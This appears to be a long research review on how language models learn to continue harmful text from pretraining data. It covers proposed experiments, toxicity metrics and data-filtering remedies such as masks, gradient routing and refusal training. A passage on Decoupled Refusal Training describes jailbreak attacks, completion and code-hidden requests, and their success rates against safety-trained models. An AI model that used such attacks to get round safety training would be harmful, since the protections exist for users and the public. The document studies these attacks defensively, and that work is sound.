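Li and colleagues' results are somewhat reassuring. Their models trained on toxic posts wrote more toxic text by default but responded better to an instruction to be respectful. They also responded better to direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. After this training, a model whose pretraining data included toxic posts at their 10% setting scored 13 for toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, while one pretrained only on clean text scored 30. With ordinary fine-tuning on good examples, the advantage was much smaller, at 26 against 28.

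Li and colleagues argue that a model trained on more toxic text represents toxicity more separately from other concepts, which makes toxicity easier to suppress without side effects. Masked text might have some of the same benefit, since Wang and colleagues' masked model also became better at recognising toxicity. But Li and colleagues trained on the toxic posts without masking, so their results don't establish this. Their scores are also averages over many prompts, and a correction that works on average could still fail once the context contains several sentences of abuse.

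## How can learned continuation be measured?

Measuring learned continuation requires comparing at least two models that trained on the same following tokens but differ in what came before those tokens. It also requires a test that distinguishes harmful output after harmful text from harmful output in general.

### A proposed experiment

In this proposed design, a developer labels the harmful spans in one set of forum threads, then trains five models on those threads in the same order and from the same starting weights. The length $k$ is fixed, for example at 50 tokens.

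| Model | Harmful span in the context | Loss on the span | Loss on the next $k$ tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmasked | present | on | on |
| Masked | present | off | on |
| Wide mask | present | off | off |
| Placeholder | replaced by a placeholder | off | on |
| Deletion | absent | none | on |

The main comparison is between the masked model and the placeholder model. Both train on the same tokens after the passage, but only the masked model has the insults in its context when it predicts those tokens. In the café thread, both learn to write "Exactly, and his brother is just the same", the masked model after two insults and the placeholder model after a blank. If the masked model then agrees with insults more often than the placeholder model, and chance can't explain the difference, the cause is that the insults were in its context during training.

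The placeholder model is an imperfect control because it can learn to be hostile after a placeholder that no user will ever type. The deletion model, which resembles Wang and colleagues' low-risk baseline, is also imperfect because it may learn to respond to ordinary text with hostility. A result that holds against both controls would be much more convincing than one that holds against only one.

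The masked model might also react more strongly to insults because it recognises them better. The wide-mask model helps rule this out. It has the same insults in its context and can still learn about them from later text, but it isn't trained on the words right after them. If it writes less harmful text after insults than the masked model does, training on those words is probably the cause. Comparing the unmasked and masked models measures the benefit of not training on the insults, which gives a scale for judging the other differences.

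These comparisons work only if the trained tokens match. The masked, placeholder and deletion models train on the same tokens, but the wide mask removes up to $k$ more per span. With a million spans and $k = 50$, that could be 50 million tokens of forum text, and a model might become less hostile just from training on less of it. The wide-mask model needs its own control, a masked model that also leaves out of the loss an equal number of harmless tokens far from any insult. Dividing the loss by the same number in every model, rather than averaging over unmasked tokens, gives each trained token equal weight. The deletion model's documents are shorter, and the developer shouldn't fill the freed space with extra text.

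### The main measure

Let $H$ be the share of a model's completions that are harmful after harmful prefixes, and $N$ the share after neutral ones. A prefix is the text the model has to continue. The measure is

$$(H_{\text{masked}} - H_{\text{control}}) - (N_{\text{masked}} - N_{\text{control}})$$

Suppose the control continues harmfully after 40% of harmful prefixes and 10% of neutral ones, and the masked model does so after 46% and 11%. The increases are 6 and 1 percentage points, so the measure is 5 points. Subtracting the increase after neutral prefixes removes changes that affect all of the model's output equally, such as a blunter style.

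A developer should report both increases as well as the difference between them. If harmful output rose by 20 points after both kinds of prefix, the difference would be zero, even though the model would be far worse.

Percentage points can also mislead when the starting rates differ. Going from 40% to 46% multiplies the odds of harmful output by 1.28. Multiplying the neutral odds by the same factor would raise the neutral rate from 10% to 12.4%, and the measure would be 3.6 points even though the odds had risen equally in both contexts. In the example, the neutral odds rose by a factor of only 1.11, so some of the effect is specific to harmful prefixes, but it looks smaller when measured in odds.

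The best prefixes would come from threads in the same forum that the model wasn't trained on. Each thread would give two prefixes, one ending just before the first run of insults and the other just after it. The café thread would give a neutral prefix ending with the cold soup and a harmful one ending with "People like him are trash." Both prefixes have the same subject and participants, which rules out many other explanations for a difference in how the model continues them.

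The test needs many prefixes. With one completion for each of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 neutral prefixes, the standard error of the 5-point result would be about 2.6 points, so the result could plausibly be due to chance. With 5,000 of each, the standard error would fall to 1.2 points.

### Measuring probabilities directly

Sampling detects only what a model actually writes. A second measure uses pairs of held-out replies to the same prefix, one harmful and one harmless, and computes

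$$\log p(\text{harmful reply} \mid \text{prefix}) - \log p(\text{harmless reply} \mid \text{prefix})$$

Suppose the control gives the harmful reply a log-probability of −30 and the harmless reply −28, a difference of −2. The masked model gives them −28.5 and −28.2, a difference of −0.3, so it has shifted by 1.7 toward the harmful reply. If the shift after a neutral prefix is 0.2, the part specific to the insult is 1.5. This means the odds of the harmful reply over the harmless one rose by a factor about 4.5 times as large after the insult as after the neutral prefix. Sampling would almost never reveal this shift, because a log-probability of −30 is about one in ten trillion. Comparing log-probabilities also avoids sampling noise, so it can detect small changes with fewer prefixes.

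Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues used a similar test in *Under the Influence* (2026) to find out where models learn grammar. They trained small models with and without the sentences that contained a given pattern, then compared the probabilities the models gave to nearly identical grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Nearly identical pairs, such as "Exactly, he's always like that" and "No, he's never like that", would help here too, because otherwise a difference in length or formality could be mistaken for a difference in harmfulness.

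The measure is less reliable when the harmful reply contains the kind of text the labeller masks. Rathi and Radford warn that a loss mask acts directly on the model's loss for masked text, so a change in that loss can exaggerate the mask's effect on the model's abilities. This problem affects the masked and placeholder models equally, but not the unmasked model. Scoring openly abusive replies separately from replies the labeller wouldn't mask makes the results easier to interpret. Sampling is still necessary, because a change in the relative probability of two very unlikely sentences may make little difference to users.

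### What RealToxicityPrompts can and can't measure

*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) established the usual way of testing how a model continues toxic text. It uses sentences from web pages linked on Reddit, scored for toxicity from 0 to 1 with Perspective. It takes 25,000 sentences from each quarter of that scale, splits each sentence in half, and scores the halves separately. The first half is the prompt. Of the resulting prompts, 21,744 were toxic, scoring at least 0.5, and 77,272 were not.

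In the original human sentences, the toxicity of the two halves was almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.08), because usually only one half was toxic. This is partly due to the sampling, since a sentence chosen for its high toxicity score has to turn toxic later if it starts mildly. The human halves are therefore a poor baseline for how people respond to abuse. By contrast, in tests of *GLaM* (2021), a large Google language model, the toxicity of the continuation closely followed that of the prompt.

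An evaluator can split the prompts at a toxicity score of 0.5, or into the four original bands, and report each group separately. Wang and colleagues pooled the scores of 2,000 prompts. A random sample of that size would include only about 440 toxic ones.

The original score also hides differences at high rates. It is the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 sampled completions is toxic. The creators of the test trained GPT-2 further on either non-toxic or toxic text, with these results:

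| Further training | After toxic prompts | After non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 48% |
| On non-toxic text | 59% | 23% |
| On toxic text | 96% | 77% |

Training on toxic text raised GPT-2's score by 29 points after non-toxic prompts but only 8 points after toxic ones, where it started at 88% and had little room to rise. The difference measure would be −21 points, but because of that limited room, it would be weak evidence that the training made GPT-2 *less* inclined to continue toxic text in particular. The average rate of harmful completions is a better measure than the share of prefixes with at least one. If 40% of completions were harmful for every prefix, practically every prefix would have at least one harmful completion among 25, so a rise to 46% would barely change that share.

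A more basic problem is that the prompts stop mid-sentence. To complete a half-finished insult, a model uses what it learned about how insults are worded, which a sentence-level mask removes from training. Learned continuation concerns the sentence after the insult. A masked model could do well on the toxic prompts and still agree with a complete insult, so the threads cut after whole sentences are a better test.

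### What to use instead of Perspective

Perspective's last day of service is December 31, 2026, according to *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* from Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs the classifier. Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to another tool. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, from January 2026, still relied on Perspective.

Perspective API's scores were never fully comparable over time. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jigsaw retrained the classifier without numbering the versions. When researchers rescored the prompts in *RealToxicityPrompts* with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a widely used benchmark. An evaluator who splits the prompts by toxicity should therefore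 use the same set of scores for every model. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts, which will allow some comparison with older work.

Hartmann and colleagues found no existing replacement with both fixed versions and a clear definition of what it measures. Detoxify, the most used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data. OpenAI can change its free moderation service without changing the name. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, open models for classifying unsafe text, let the evaluator write the definition of harm, but the results depend on that wording. For new work, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or open classifiers with calibrated scores.

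Many current safety tests use a language model as the judge. In *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), the judge gets the harmful request and the response, and decides whether the response complies. The judge's prompt would need to change for this experiment, because nobody in the café thread requests anything. The judge could instead decide whether the new text endorses, extends or adds to the harm already in the prefix.

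### Scoring mistakes and weak comparisons

A judge that scores completions without seeing their prefixes would miss hostile agreement, like the remark about the brother, and make a masked model look safer than it is. Even with the prefix, the judge may be too lenient, since the language models that Yue and Vance tested seemed to treat a toxic reply as milder when it followed another toxic comment. Comparing the judge's scores with human ratings for a sample of completions, after both toxic and non-toxic prefixes, would show how large that bias is.

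The opposite mistake is to count a harmless quotation as harm. "Calling him trash is cruel" repeats part of an insult to object to it, and Hartmann and colleagues list such objections among the text that Perspective wrongly flagged. The judge in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) is explicitly instructed not to penalise a refusal for naming a harmful topic. A similar rule for quotations would help, because without it a model that had learned to rebut insults could score as more harmful than one that ignored them.

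Completions should be sampled randomly, because greedy decoding can hide the effect. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested 1.7-billion-parameter models before any assistant training. They gave the models the beginnings of harmful texts and sampled continuations with five random seeds. The models trained only on safe text were the least safe in this test. Developers therefore need to measure how often a control model trained without harmful data continues harmful text, rather than assume the rate is low.

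Very small models may be too weak to test this way. Rathi and Radford found that their models below 1.8 billion parameters did too badly on question-answering benchmarks to show whether filtering had worked. A model that can't stay coherent after an insult will rarely endorse it, whatever it learned in training. If the unmasked model, which is trained directly on abuse, shows no clear increase in harmful continuation, the test probably can't detect the weaker effect of training on the text that follows the abuse.

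Sampling with several seeds also doesn't replace training several models. Two training runs on the same data can differ by chance, and sampling more completions from the same pair of models won't remove that difference. Suppose the main measure varies between pairs of runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. With three pairs, the 95% confidence interval would be about ±5 points, so the 5-point effect in the example might not be distinguishable from zero. Eight pairs would narrow the interval to ±1.7 points.

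### Tracing a reply back to the training text

If the masked model does continue insults more often, the next step is to find which following tokens taught it to. Influence functions, which Coalson and colleagues used to choose tokens to penalise, can help with this without any retraining. Grosse and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied them to models with up to 52 billion parameters. For a training text $z$, the estimated influence on an output is, up to a constant,

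$$I(z) \approx \nabla f^{\top} (G + \lambda I)^{-1}\, \nabla \log p(z)$$

$f$ is the log-probability of a chosen completion given its prompt, such as a harmful reply after an insult. The two gradients measure how the model's parameters affect the probability of that reply and of the training text. If they point in similar directions, training on the text makes the reply more likely. The matrix $G$ adjusts for the curvature of the loss, $I$ is the identity matrix, and the small number $\lambda$ keeps the calculation stable.

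The log-probability of a text is a sum over its tokens, so the estimate can be split between them. Grosse and colleagues also separate a token's role as a target from its role as context. For the target role, they ask what would happen if the token's loss were zero, as it is under a loss mask. For the context role, they shrink the numbers that represent the token in the model's input. If the model learned continuation from the café thread, the remark about the brother should have a high target-role score and the insults a high context-role score.

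The target-role scores take fairly little compute. Calculating them involves moving the parameters slightly in the direction that makes the chosen reply more likely, then checking which training tokens also became more probable. For the completion "hydrogen and oxygen" after "Water is composed of", the most influential text contained the same sentence. A simpler way of dividing the influence among tokens highlighted "of". The separate scores identified "hydrogen" as a target and "water" as context, which makes much more sense.

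Some newer methods would need changes to measure learned continuation. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) also scores tokens by how their probabilities change, but uses only the size of the change, not its direction. A rebuttal that discourages harmful replies could therefore score as highly as an endorsement that encourages them.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses another difficulty, that averaging scores over a document can hide the few tokens that matter. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each one. Standard methods often failed to find those documents, and did worse when more documents taught the same fact, partly because the gradient of the ordinary loss shrinks as a token becomes predictable.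 The researchers replaced that loss with $-\log[p/(1-p)]$, which makes the gradient 20 times larger for a token with probability 0.95. They also averaged only the highest token scores in each document. With both changes, the share of correct documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points. Both problems seem likely in forum data, where a short "Exactly" may matter more than the rest of a long thread and thousands of threads teach the same habit.

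Even good influence scores can rank the wrong text highly. Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether three methods could find the sentences that had taught their models a grammatical pattern or a fact. For phrases like "there are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the right pattern, but for words like "himself", at most 30% did. For facts, the best figure was 35%. Many of the other sentences were less directly related. For example, a search for the source of a fact about Paris and France often returned sentences that mentioned only Paris. A search for the source of a hostile reply might similarly return threads that share only a topic with it, such as brothers or cafés. Subtracting each token's influence on a harmless reply to the same insult should remove some of these false matches.

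Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests, partly because a change in a model's parameters doesn't always produce a matching change in its behaviour.

Retraining is the most reliable check on the scores. A developer could mask the highest-scoring following tokens, train the model again, and compare it with one trained with an equal number of randomly chosen following tokens masked. If the scores are right, the first model should continue insults less often than the second. This can take a lot of compute even for small models. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which used retraining to check influence scores for grammar, needed about 5,700 GPU-hours.

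## Do wider masks, hidden passages or removable parameters prevent it?

Wider masks, hidden passages and removable parameters can each weaken learned continuation, but each also reduces what the model learns from harmful text or the text around it. A model learns to continue a passage when it trains on the tokens that follow with the passage in context. A developer can stop training on those tokens, hide the passage when the model predicts them, or confine the resulting updates to parameters that can be deleted later.

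| Remedy | Does the model train on the following tokens? | Can it read the passage when it predicts them? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss mask alone | yes | yes |
| Wider mask | not inside the wider mask | yes |
| Removal | yes | no, it reads a placeholder |
| Attention blocking | yes | no |
| Gradient routing | yes, but mainly in parameters deleted later | yes |

### Masking a window after the passage

The simplest wider mask extends each masked span by a fixed number of tokens. In the café thread, a 15-token extension would cover "Exactly, and his brother is just the same" even if the labeller didn't recognise the sentence as hostile.

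Wider masks can quickly cover much of a document. In a 1,000-token document, three masked spans of 30 tokens take up 9% of the text. Masking another 100 tokens after each span raises that to 39%, if the added windows don't overlap. If 2% of a corpus consists of such documents, the windows mask only another 0.6% of its training tokens, but nearly all of those tokens come from argumentative forum text. The model still has to process the masked tokens, so the developer saves no computation.

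A window is also cruder than a better labeller, because it masks rebuttals and changes of subject along with the harmful replies. The model then has to predict what comes right after an insult by generalising from other contexts. In the closest of these, the insult is about 100 tokens back, so generalising from them could help if most threads have calmed down by then.

The right window length depends on how quickly harm returns to its usual rate after the harmful passage. Suppose harm is 40 percentage points more common than usual in the first sentence after an insult, and this excess halves with each further sentence. If sentences are 20 tokens long, a 100-token window covers five of them, and the excess in the sixth is only about 1 point. If the excess instead shrinks by a tenth per sentence, it is still about 24 points in the sixth, and the window has removed a lot of text without solving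 the problem. A developer can measure this rate of decline in the data before choosing a length.

The main objection to masking a window of tokens after the passage is that those tokens also teach the model to understand the passage. The nearest sentences probably teach it the most, since they respond to the insult most directly. With the window masked, the model can learn this only from more distant text.

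The widest mask runs from the first insult to the end of the document. No later token then has a loss, so the insult has no effect on training, and the developer could get the same result with less compute by cutting the document off at the first insult. Masking only to the end of the section discards less text, but still wastes harmless text. In Rathi and Radford's medical data, a document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half the tokens in them were medical by the researchers' token labels.

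The best evidence for a window is indirect. Coalson and colleagues' penalty on toxic tokens worked better when it also covered the neighbouring tokens, but a penalty pushes probabilities down, which a mask doesn't do.

### Lowering the labelling threshold

Lowering the threshold for masking widens the mask according to content instead of position. This masks faintly hostile replies wherever they occur and keeps clearly harmless ones in the loss, but it can still miss agreement that contains no hostile words.

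Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models at thresholds that filtered between 3% and 50% of all tokens. They compared filtering individual tokens with filtering whole documents. When both methods damaged medical ability equally, as measured by the loss on medical text, token filtering did less damage to biology, the closest subject they wanted to keep.

In a second sweep, with loss masking, stricter masks worked better in larger models but somewhat reduced general ability. The proposed explanation is that a very cautious classifier removes nearly all the unwanted text and most of the rest, but a large enough model can learn the wanted subjects from what remains. This approach suits a developer with plenty of text and computing power. It is less suitable for masking abuse, because harmless replies to insults are scarce and are exactly what the model needs to learn from.

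A developer could lower the labeller's threshold only after a masked span, which would mask fewer harmless sentences than lowering it everywhere. In the earlier example of a million sentences, 5,000 follow a masked insult, of which 2,000 are harmful and 3,000 are harmless. A labeller that catches 60% of the harmful ones and masks no harmless ones leaves a learned rate of 21%. If a lower threshold catches 95% of the harmful ones but also masks 40% of the harmless ones, the loss covers 100 harmful and 1,800 harmless sentences, and the learned rate falls to about 5%. That masks 1,200 harmless sentences. Using the same threshold throughout the corpus would mask up to 396,000, though the error rate would probably be lower on ordinary text. The figures are invented, but the difference arises because few sentences follow an insult.

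Any of these masks should be in place from the start of training. When Rathi and Radford began loss masking 40% of the way through, it was about a tenth as effective as masking throughout.

### Replacing the passage with a placeholder

Removing the harmful passage keeps the tokens after it in the loss but changes the context before them. The model may then associate a reply's hostility with the placeholder or with the harmless text before it.

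In Yuan and colleagues' experiments with wrong tokens, changing the context available to later predictions helped, but masking the loss did not. This is one reason to expect hiding the passage from later predictions to work better than a loss mask.

Rathi and Radford made the most direct comparison of masking and removal. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages and tried to keep them from learning medicine, using the same token labels for both methods.

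At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with removal needed more than 7,000 times as much computation as an unfiltered model to reach the same loss on medical text. A model trained with whole documents filtered out needed about 30 times as much.

To test how easily the models could learn medicine afterwards, the researchers fine-tuned each one on medical articles until it matched the unfiltered model. For comparison, they included a model that had learned medicine normally and then undergone unlearning, which scrambles a model's internal representation of a subject after pretraining. In a separate test, they trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones.

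| Method | Text needed to relearn medicine, compared with unlearning | Refusals after refusal training |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.5 times | almost as many for ordinary questions as for medical ones |
| Loss masking | 3 times | slightly fewer medical refusals than the unfiltered model |
| Removal | 13 times | twice as many medical refusals as the unfiltered model |

When the researchers trained the models to refuse with a single special token instead of a sentence, masking caught up with the unfiltered model, but removal still did much better than both.

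The paper also includes the models' answers to five randomly chosen medical questions. The masked model attributed botulism to "Bullying, peer pressure, and social media", while the removal model described it as a kind of cell division. Asked about diabetic eye disease, the masked model gave advice about diabetes, while the removal model ended up discussing therapy. But on blood clots, the removal model stayed closer to the subject. Both models mostly wrote fluent nonsense, and five answers are too few to show that their errors differ in kind.

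These results concern medical knowledge, so they are only indirect evidence about harmful continuation. Everything a model learns from the masked medical text is unwanted, but removing what it learns from masked abuse would take away its ability to recognise an insult along with its tendency to go along with one.

Filtering may weaken a model's ability to make fine distinctions more than broad ones. Rathi and Radford's filtered models could tell medical from non-medical text almost as well as unfiltered ones, and the gap shrank as the models grew. But small models trained with token filtering were much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A forum moderator needs to make similarly fine distinctions, such as between an insult and a complaint that quotes one.

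Independent results show a smaller advantage for removal. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also used medicine as the unwanted subject and trained models of up to about a billion parameters. Their largest model trained with removal needed 2.16 times as much text to relearn medicine as one of the same size trained on filtered documents. Rathi and Radford's figures imply a ratio of nearly nine at 1.8 billion parameters. The studies differ in model size and in how much text the filters took out, so the results don't contradict each other, but the advantage depends on the setup.

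In Glarou and Jaggi's test, removing the parameters also left the loss on ordinary text 0.06 higher than an unfiltered model's, while document filtering lowered it by 0.02. By their measure, training on 230,000 tokens of medical text was enough to undo the removal, and that is a very small amount for anyone who has a copy of the model.

Their own method filters out medical documents, then interrupts ordinary training every 50 steps for one step that makes some of those documents less probable. For the largest model, relearning took 20 times as much text as after filtering alone, and the loss on ordinary text rose by only 0.01.

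In their smallest model, this worked somewhat better on whole documents than on the medical tokens alone, with a relearning ratio of 3.05 compared with at most 2.94. The text around the medical tokens could therefore matter too, though the researchers suggest that noisy token labels may explain the difference. Applied to forum threads, the method would make the replies less likely along with the insults, including replies that defend the target. Like the unlikelihood loss, it would also train the model against harmless text that was flagged by mistake.

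### Blocking attention to the passage

A developer can also leave the harmful passage in place and block later tokens from attending to it. This adds a rule to the attention mask, which already blocks each token from attending to the ones after it.

If the loss excludes the span and no later token can attend to it, the span has almost no effect on training. The remaining effect comes from the first token after the span, which the model predicts from its state at the span's last token. To remove this effect, the developer has to leave that prediction out of the loss or insert a neutral token after the span that can't attend to it either. Full blocking then amounts to deleting the passage and leaving a gap, and it has the same drawbacks as deletion.

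Partial blocking could hide the insult from only the next 100 tokens. The model would still see the insult when predicting later text, and could learn to recognise it. Replies within those 100 tokens would no longer teach the model to agree with insults, but they could still teach it to be hostile about soup.

Hiding spans from later tokens is practical. *Multi-Token Prediction via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes language models trained to predict several tokens at once, using an attention mask that lets ordinary tokens attend to all earlier ordinary tokens but not to certain spans. The mask generator can change the position, length and number of these spans. The method's purpose is unrelated to safety, but the same code could hide harmful spans.

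*A Generative Approach to LLM Harmfulness Mitigation with Red Flag Tokens* (2025) trains a model to write a special token when text turns harmful, and lists blocking attention to the harmful text before that token as a design option. The model would then have to store information about the harmful text in the token itself. In pretraining, the model could use a token like this to predict the following text knowing that something hostile came before, but without access to the details. It could still learn to agree with whatever the token stood for.

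Blocking worked well in an older experiment, but under conditions that don't carry over easily. *Knowledgeable Salient Span Mask for Enhancing Language Models as Knowledge Base* (2022) used an algorithm to find tokens that hurt the performance of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, and hid them from all other tokens. Pilot experiments with hand-picked irrelevant tokens had improved results on three tasks. But the hidden tokens were irrelevant rather than dangerous, and they stayed hidden when the model was tested. A chatbot has to read the insults its users paste in. If blocking had hidden every insult during training, the chatbot would have to rely on what it had learned from other text.

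### Training parameters that can be deleted

Gradient routing lets the model read and train on harmful text but controls where it stores what it learns. Cloud and colleagues introduced the method in 2024. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called Selective Gradient Masking, which works as follows:

1. The developer reserves a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject. In the larger of the two main experiments, this was one of 32 attention heads, which are parallel units of attention, and 64 of the 4,096 units that process each token separately.
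2. A classifier sorts the training text into unwanted text, text that is confidently harmless, and a remainder that it leaves unlabelled.
3. On unwanted text, the whole model makes its predictions, but training changes only the reserved parameters.
4. On confidently harmless text, the reserved parameters are set to zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
5. On unlabelled text, the whole model trains normally.
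6. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero for good.

If a developer labelled the whole café thread as unwanted, training on the remark about the brother would change only the reserved parameters, even though the remark contains no abusive words. Deleting those parameters should then remove much of what the model had learned about agreeing with insults.

The method's main attraction is that it can help even with unwanted text that the classifier misses. Once the reserved parameters have begun to specialise, the model tends to use them for similar unlabelled text too, so training on that text changes them more than the other parameters. Shilov and colleagues call this absorption.

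They measured leakage with children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the unwanted subject. They left some of the Spanish unlabelled, as if a classifier had missed it, then compared the finished model with ordinary models trained on known amounts of Spanish. In one run, they left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted the removable parameters, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the remaining parameters. In the largest model, with 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. Smaller models leaked more. With ordinary filtering, all of the missed text counts as leaked.

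Spanish is an easy case, however, because almost any Spanish sentence resembles the labelled ones. A reply to abuse, such as "Exactly, and his brother is just the same", looks like ordinary English. The reserved parameters might still absorb it, since the insults before it should activate them while the model predicts the reply. Whether this happens is an open question, and an important one, because a labeller is most likely to miss sentences like these.

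In the second, more realistic experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, using labels for whole articles. At any given level of general knowledge, their model had less knowledge of biology than models trained on filtered articles. The method's penalty on general subjects was equivalent to losing about 5% of the training computation. Relearning biology took 350 steps, the same as after strict filtering, compared with 50 after unlearning. The method's advantage over filtering is therefore mostly that it copes better with imperfect labels.

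Deleting the reserved parameters would probably also remove much of what the model had learned about recognising abuse. A developer could keep two versions, the complete one to sort comments for moderators and the reduced one to write text for everyone else. Shilov and colleagues tried this with biology. The table gives the share of ordinary training computation that would produce the same knowledge of biology.

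| Setting | Before deletion | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Strict routing | 15% | 1% |
| Looser routing | 70% | 12% |

Strict routing removed biology knowledge almost entirely, but the full model had never learned it well because so few parameters could store it. Looser routing made the full model much more useful but left more biology knowledge behind after deletion. A developer who wants the full model to recognize abuse well would have to accept some remaining tendency to continue it in the model with those parameters deleted.

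Absorption has looked less pronounced in larger models. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters and gave them a separate removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. When the labels were complete, removing a module worked about as well as filtering the subject out of the training data.

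They then labelled only half the training data for an 800-million-parameter model. After they removed the modules, the model did as well on the unwanted subjects as an ordinary model trained with 60% of the computation. With filtering, the figure was 85%. Absorption clearly helped, but 60% is far from complete removal, and it is quite plausible that labels for abuse would miss half the harmful replies.

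In both studies, the missing labels were spread at random, whereas a labeller for abuse tends to miss the same kinds of reply. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) comes closer to this situation because it applies gradient routing to behaviour instead of knowledge and uses monitors with systematic blind spots. It tests models with up to 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its own answers, and up to 32 billion in fine-tuning. The routed updates go into small modules added to a pretrained model, so the experiments don't test what a model learns from masked threads during pretraining.

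Two limits seem especially relevant to abuse. Roland and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to separate an unwanted ability from a wanted one if the two overlap heavily. Agreeing with an insult uses much the same language as agreeing with a restaurant review. They also don't know whether the separation would survive later training, such as turning the model into an assistant.

The other limit is that the harmful text is already in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their models to remain vulnerable when a user supplies dangerous information, as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models were. If a model learned from forum threads to side with insults, deleting parameters may remove that tendency, but not the model's general ability to continue a text.

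## Can a model be taught to stop instead of continuing?

If training on the tokens after a harmful passage can teach a model to continue it, training on tokens that object or end the text should teach the model to object or stop. Fine-tuning experiments mostly support this. There is less evidence from pretraining, where nobody seems to have combined a stop signal with a loss mask.

In the earlier worked example, 90% recall left a learned rate of 19%. If the developer replaced each masked reply with an objection and trained on it, the loss would cover all 100 replies, including the 7 harmful ones that the labeller missed, and the learned rate would fall to 7%. With 40% recall, it would fall from 58% to 42%, because the model would still be trained on the 42 harmful replies that the labeller missed.

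The developer could instead end the text right after the insult. An idealised model would then learn to stop after every insult the labeller flags, whatever people wrote next. The labeller would only have to recognise the insults, not replies like the one about the brother. But the model would no longer learn from the harmless replies either.

### Refusing partway through an answer

According to *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), existing fine-tuning methods that teach a model to abandon a bad answer typically mask the harmful part of that answer.

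Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2025) developed Decoupled Refusal Training in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*. They started from the observation, also made by Qi and colleagues, that safety data lacks examples that refuse partway through an answer. Over 800 attack prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 478 times within its first five tokens and only twice after that.

Each of their safety examples has a harmful question $q$, a safe answer $r$ and a harmful answer $\hat r$. The loss is

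$$L = -\log p(r \mid q, \hat r_{<k}) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{|\hat r|} \log p(\text{sorry} \mid q, \hat r_{<t})$$

where $k$ is a random cut-off point. The first term trains the model to give the safe answer after the opening of the harmful one. That opening is only context, exactly as under a loss mask. The second term goes through the whole harmful answer and trains the model to write "sorry" at every position. Harmful tokens are never targets in either term.

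The second term also lowers the probability of the harmful token that came next in the text, which a mask can't do. The probabilities at each position add up to 1, so raising the probability of "sorry" takes probability away from that token.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-70B on 60,000 ordinary instructions and 3,000 harmful questions, then tried six kinds of attack. In the completion attack, they removed the chat formatting and reworded the question as a statement for the model to continue. In the code attack, they hid the request in a programming task. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

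| Safety training | Completion attack | Code attack | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard refusals | 95% | 86% | 71% |
| Harmful opening, then safe answer | 25% | 88% | 47% |
| "Sorry" at every position | 5% | 28% | 15% |
| Both | 4% | 22% | 9% |

The second row shows the simplest test of training on a masked harmful passage followed by a good continuation. This training helped a great deal when the model had to continue a text, but not at all when the request was hidden in code. Training the model to switch at every position worked much better than training it to switch once per example. The full method lowered helpfulness only slightly, from 81.9 to 81.4.

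In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) had less success with one switch from unsafe to safe text per example. They trained models to follow an unsafe opening with a reset token and then a safe answer, with no loss on the opening. When the model writes the token, the software deletes everything before it. After this training, Llama-3-8B used the token on only 0.2% of safety prompts, and its rate of unsafe answers fell only from 5.3% to 4.8%. Adding direct preference optimisation raised the use of the token to 49.9% and cut unsafe answers to 1.5%.

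That experiment used only 1,367 safety examples, which may be too few to establish a habit. Pretraining could supply millions. Still, the result suggests that a model trained to stop after a masked passage won't necessarily do so.

### Rewriting the text that follows

The closest match in pretraining is *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026), which keeps an unsafe passage as context and trains the model on a safer version of the next 128 tokens. A fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model writes the safer version, copying the original continuation where it was already safe. The unsafe passage is context but not a target in that example, as it would be under a loss mask.

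The researchers trained 1.4-billion-parameter models from scratch on web documents selected for unsafe content. A model trained on the original continuations averaged 85.2 on safety, and one trained on the rewritten continuations averaged 96.7. But both models wrote very badly, and garbled text can easily pass as safe. A judge preferred their text to an existing Llama model's only 1% to 2% of the time.

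A second experiment, starting from the existing Llama model, is more convincing. Training on rewritten continuations raised the model's safety score from 76.9 to about 85, and its writing stayed about as good as before. In the full method, the model also writes its own continuations, and a judge picks which ones to reinforce. With 16 attempts per passage, this raised the score to 91.1.

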